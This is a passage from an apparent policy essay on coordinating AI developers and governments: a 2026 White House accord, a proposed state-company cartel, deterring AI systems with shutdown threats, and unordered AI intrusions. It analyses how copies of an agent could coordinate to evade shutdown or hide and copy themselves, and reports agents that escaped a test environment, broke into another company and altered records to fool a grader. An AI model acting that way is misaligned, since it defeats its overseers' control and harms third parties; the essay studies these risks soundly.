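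Older promises are no easier to enforce. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) quotes OpenAI's charter, which says that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to AGI first, OpenAI will stop competing and help it. OpenAI would decide for itself whether any rival met that description.

Competition for staff may be a more dependable source of pressure. Amodei says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices made them choose it. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, which quotes this passage, replies that Anthropic also encourages others to race by racing itself. Recruitment can spread a practice if adopting it hurts a company less than losing good engineers would, but it is much less likely to persuade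 a company to give up a year's lead.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to monitor their models' capabilities during training and deployment, and to prevent the models from breaking into computer systems in unintended ways. They also agreed to have an internal team and an outside auditor check these controls, and an independent board committee oversee the results. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* reports that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements and that Trump called it morally binding.

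The accord doesn't limit the speed of AI development or the capabilities of any model, and it defines its audits loosely. Kumari, in *US AI accord*, notes that it names no common auditor or testing method. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, adds that it doesn't explain who is qualified to be an auditor or what independence requires, so companies could keep their promise whether their audits were thorough or superficial. Desai runs a firm that sells such audits and would gain from stricter rules, but her point still holds, because an auditor that helped design a company's controls, for instance, would be judging its own work.

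In November, Amodei (2026) proposed principles for AI legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* and listed steps that Anthropic had taken towards them voluntarily. On 3 December, the White House met the six companies to set deadlines. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the companies agreed to form the internal teams and hire outside auditors by the end of 2026, and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. They will also "aim" to have their board committees meet by then.

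Deadlines make it easier to see who has failed to comply, and a company that lied to investors or customers about an audit could face legal trouble. But the accord does not bind Chinese developers, so it does nothing to reassure American companies that fear falling behind them.

### A cartel of states and companies

Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, recommend that the leading AI states and companies form a cartel. (The American Conservative uses the word as an accusation.) The cartel would try to keep military AI visibly different from civilian AI, so that rivals could see what they faced without inspecting everything. It would not try to slow AI.

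Vaynman and Volpe find the history of rockets encouraging. In the 1960s the superpowers deployed nuclear missiles and space launchers in much the same way. By the 1970s they had put the missiles in hardened underground silos and kept the launchers above ground, which made the two easy to tell apart. Vaynman and Volpe think governments could deliberately create a similar difference between military and civilian AI. Governments might require military AI to carry a digital watermark, use special chips, run on isolated networks, or give reasons for its decisions that people can check. Participating countries would audit each other and share advanced military AI only with countries that followed the rules.

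Companies might join for commercial reasons. Timber firms accept inspections of their forests because certified wood sells for more. The American chemical industry supported the treaty banning chemical weapons partly because it stood to lose about $600 million a year if it was shut out of regulated markets. Governments are large customers, so they can give AI companies similar incentives by refusing to buy from anyone outside the cartel.

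Members would still be tempted to cheat. Vaynman and Volpe accept that the cartel can work only if any secret advantage is fairly small and short-lived. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company gains 5 a month by secretly breaking the rules and loses 20 in contracts once inspectors find out. The company comes out ahead if it hides the cheating for more than four months. If automated research made the monthly gain ten times larger, inspectors would have to discover the cheating within about 12 days to keep it from being profitable.

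The cartel is therefore most likely to fail if AI progress becomes very fast, which is when rivals would have most to fear from each other. Watermarks can identify military systems, but a missing watermark doesn't show that a system is civilian, because a government with something to hide would leave it off. Isolated networks and special hardware work better, as long as inspectors can find the buildings. None of these measures would help against a civilian system that attacked someone on its own.

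### Can anyone deter an AI system?

The political scientist John Herz observed in 1957 that air power and nuclear weapons had broken the hard shell that used to protect a state's territory. Each state's people became hostages for its good behaviour. An AI system that escaped its developer's control would have no cities, population or industry to lose, and no voters or generals who might turn against it after a defeat.

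People could deter an AI system by threatening to switch it off, if the system expected them to do so and cared about avoiding it. The system might care because being switched off would prevent it from finishing its task, even if it did not fear death as people do.

Suppose an agent scores 60 on a test if it follows the rules, 100 if it breaks them unnoticed, and nothing if its developer catches it and switches it off. If the chance of getting caught is d, breaking the rules earns an average score of 100 × (1 − d). An agent that wants the highest average score should therefore follow the rules once d is above 40 per cent.

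This result changes if there are many copies of the agent. Suppose there are 20, each of which cares only about whether at least one of them succeeds. Even if the developer has a 90 per cent chance of catching each copy, the chance that it misses at least one is 1 − 0.9^20, or about 88 per cent, so switching off only the copies it catches would hardly deter the group. The developer would do much better to switch off all 20 as soon as it caught one. The group's best option would then be for a single copy to break the rules, with a 10 per cent chance of success.

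This remedy works only while the developer controls every copy of the system. If one is already running on somebody else's computers, the threat is much weaker. The threat may also backfire, because a system that expects its developer to switch it off has a reason to hide its behaviour or copy itself elsewhere first, much as a state that is about to lose its deterrent has a reason to act early.

Civilian control of armies may be a better comparison than deterrence between states. A government arms its soldiers to defend the country, but they could use the same weapons to overthrow the government. In *Armed Servants* (2003), the political scientist Peter Feaver treats this as a problem of supervision, in which soldiers' obedience depends partly on whether they expect civilians to notice and punish disobedience. AI developers have a similar problem, because the abilities that make an agent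 useful also make it dangerous if it disobeys.

Dictators who fear a coup often promote loyal officers over competent ones, divide the command and stop units from sharing information. This protects the dictator but makes the army worse at fighting, so he may have to relax these controls when facing a foreign invasion. Developers likewise limit what their AI agents can access and whom they can communicate with, which makes the agents less useful. A developer in a close race may feel pressure to relax these limits, so competition could weaken companies' control over their own systems.

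The comparison has limits. Developers can retrain a model and read records of much of what it does, which no ruler can do with a general. But officers have families, careers and a country they usually don't want to ruin, and nobody can count on an AI system having any equivalent. The need to constantly maintain civilian control is the lesson that carries over best. Just as an army that obeyed last year may not obey next year, a model that passed its safety tests may behave differently when it has new tools or a harder task.

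### Attacks that nobody ordered

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well an unreleased model could exploit software flaws. Agents running the model got out of their test environment, coordinated with each other and broke into Hugging Face, though nobody at OpenAI had told them to attack another company. The American Conservative reports that the agents expected to find answers to the test there and later tried to fool the automated grader by altering records of what they had done. METR, which investigated the attack, thought the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scoring worked, and reported that about 700 of some 1,200 took part.

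Other developers have had similar incidents on a smaller scale. Infosecurity Magazine reports that Anthropic has disclosed four cases in which its Claude models entered other organisations' systems without permission, and that Meta has disclosed one in which a model reached beyond its test environment.

Hugging Face was an American company, and OpenAI eventually explained what had happened. If the agents had broken into a Chinese power company instead, Chinese investigators would have traced a skilled and coordinated intrusion to a leading American AI developer. If OpenAI had then said that nobody ordered the attack, it would have sounded like a cover story.

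How a government interpreted the intrusion would probably depend on the political situation, as Pakistan's response to India's stray missile may have done in 2022. Suppose a government traces ten intrusions to a rival country's AI companies in a calm year, and nine are accidents. If deliberate attacks became 20 times as common during a crisis and accidents stayed at the same level, there would be 20 deliberate attacks for every nine accidents, and the share of intrusions that were deliberate would rise from 10 per cent to about 69 per cent. A government that assumed every intrusion in a crisis was deliberate would usually be right, but nearly a third of the time it would be blaming its rival for an accident.

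Frequent accidents would also help governments disguise deliberate attacks. A state could direct a company's agents at a rival's infrastructure and then blame a failed experiment. The victim would have to choose between punishing apparent accidents, which might start a war over a mistake, and excusing them, which would invite more such attacks.

One solution might be to hold each government responsible for the damage its companies' AI agents do, regardless of intent, and to demand compensation before considering retaliation. Governments would then have a stronger reason to supervise their developers. The incident channel that Washington and Beijing are developing could help them settle such cases, provided the company discovers the problem in time to report it. A large payment might settle a dispute over a short power cut, but it would be much less likely to satisfy a government if people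 had died.

Neither government can fully promise to leave a well-behaved rival alone if its own companies' agents sometimes attack without orders. China could leave every American AI project untouched and still suffer an intrusion from one of them. It would then have less reason to refrain from sabotage.
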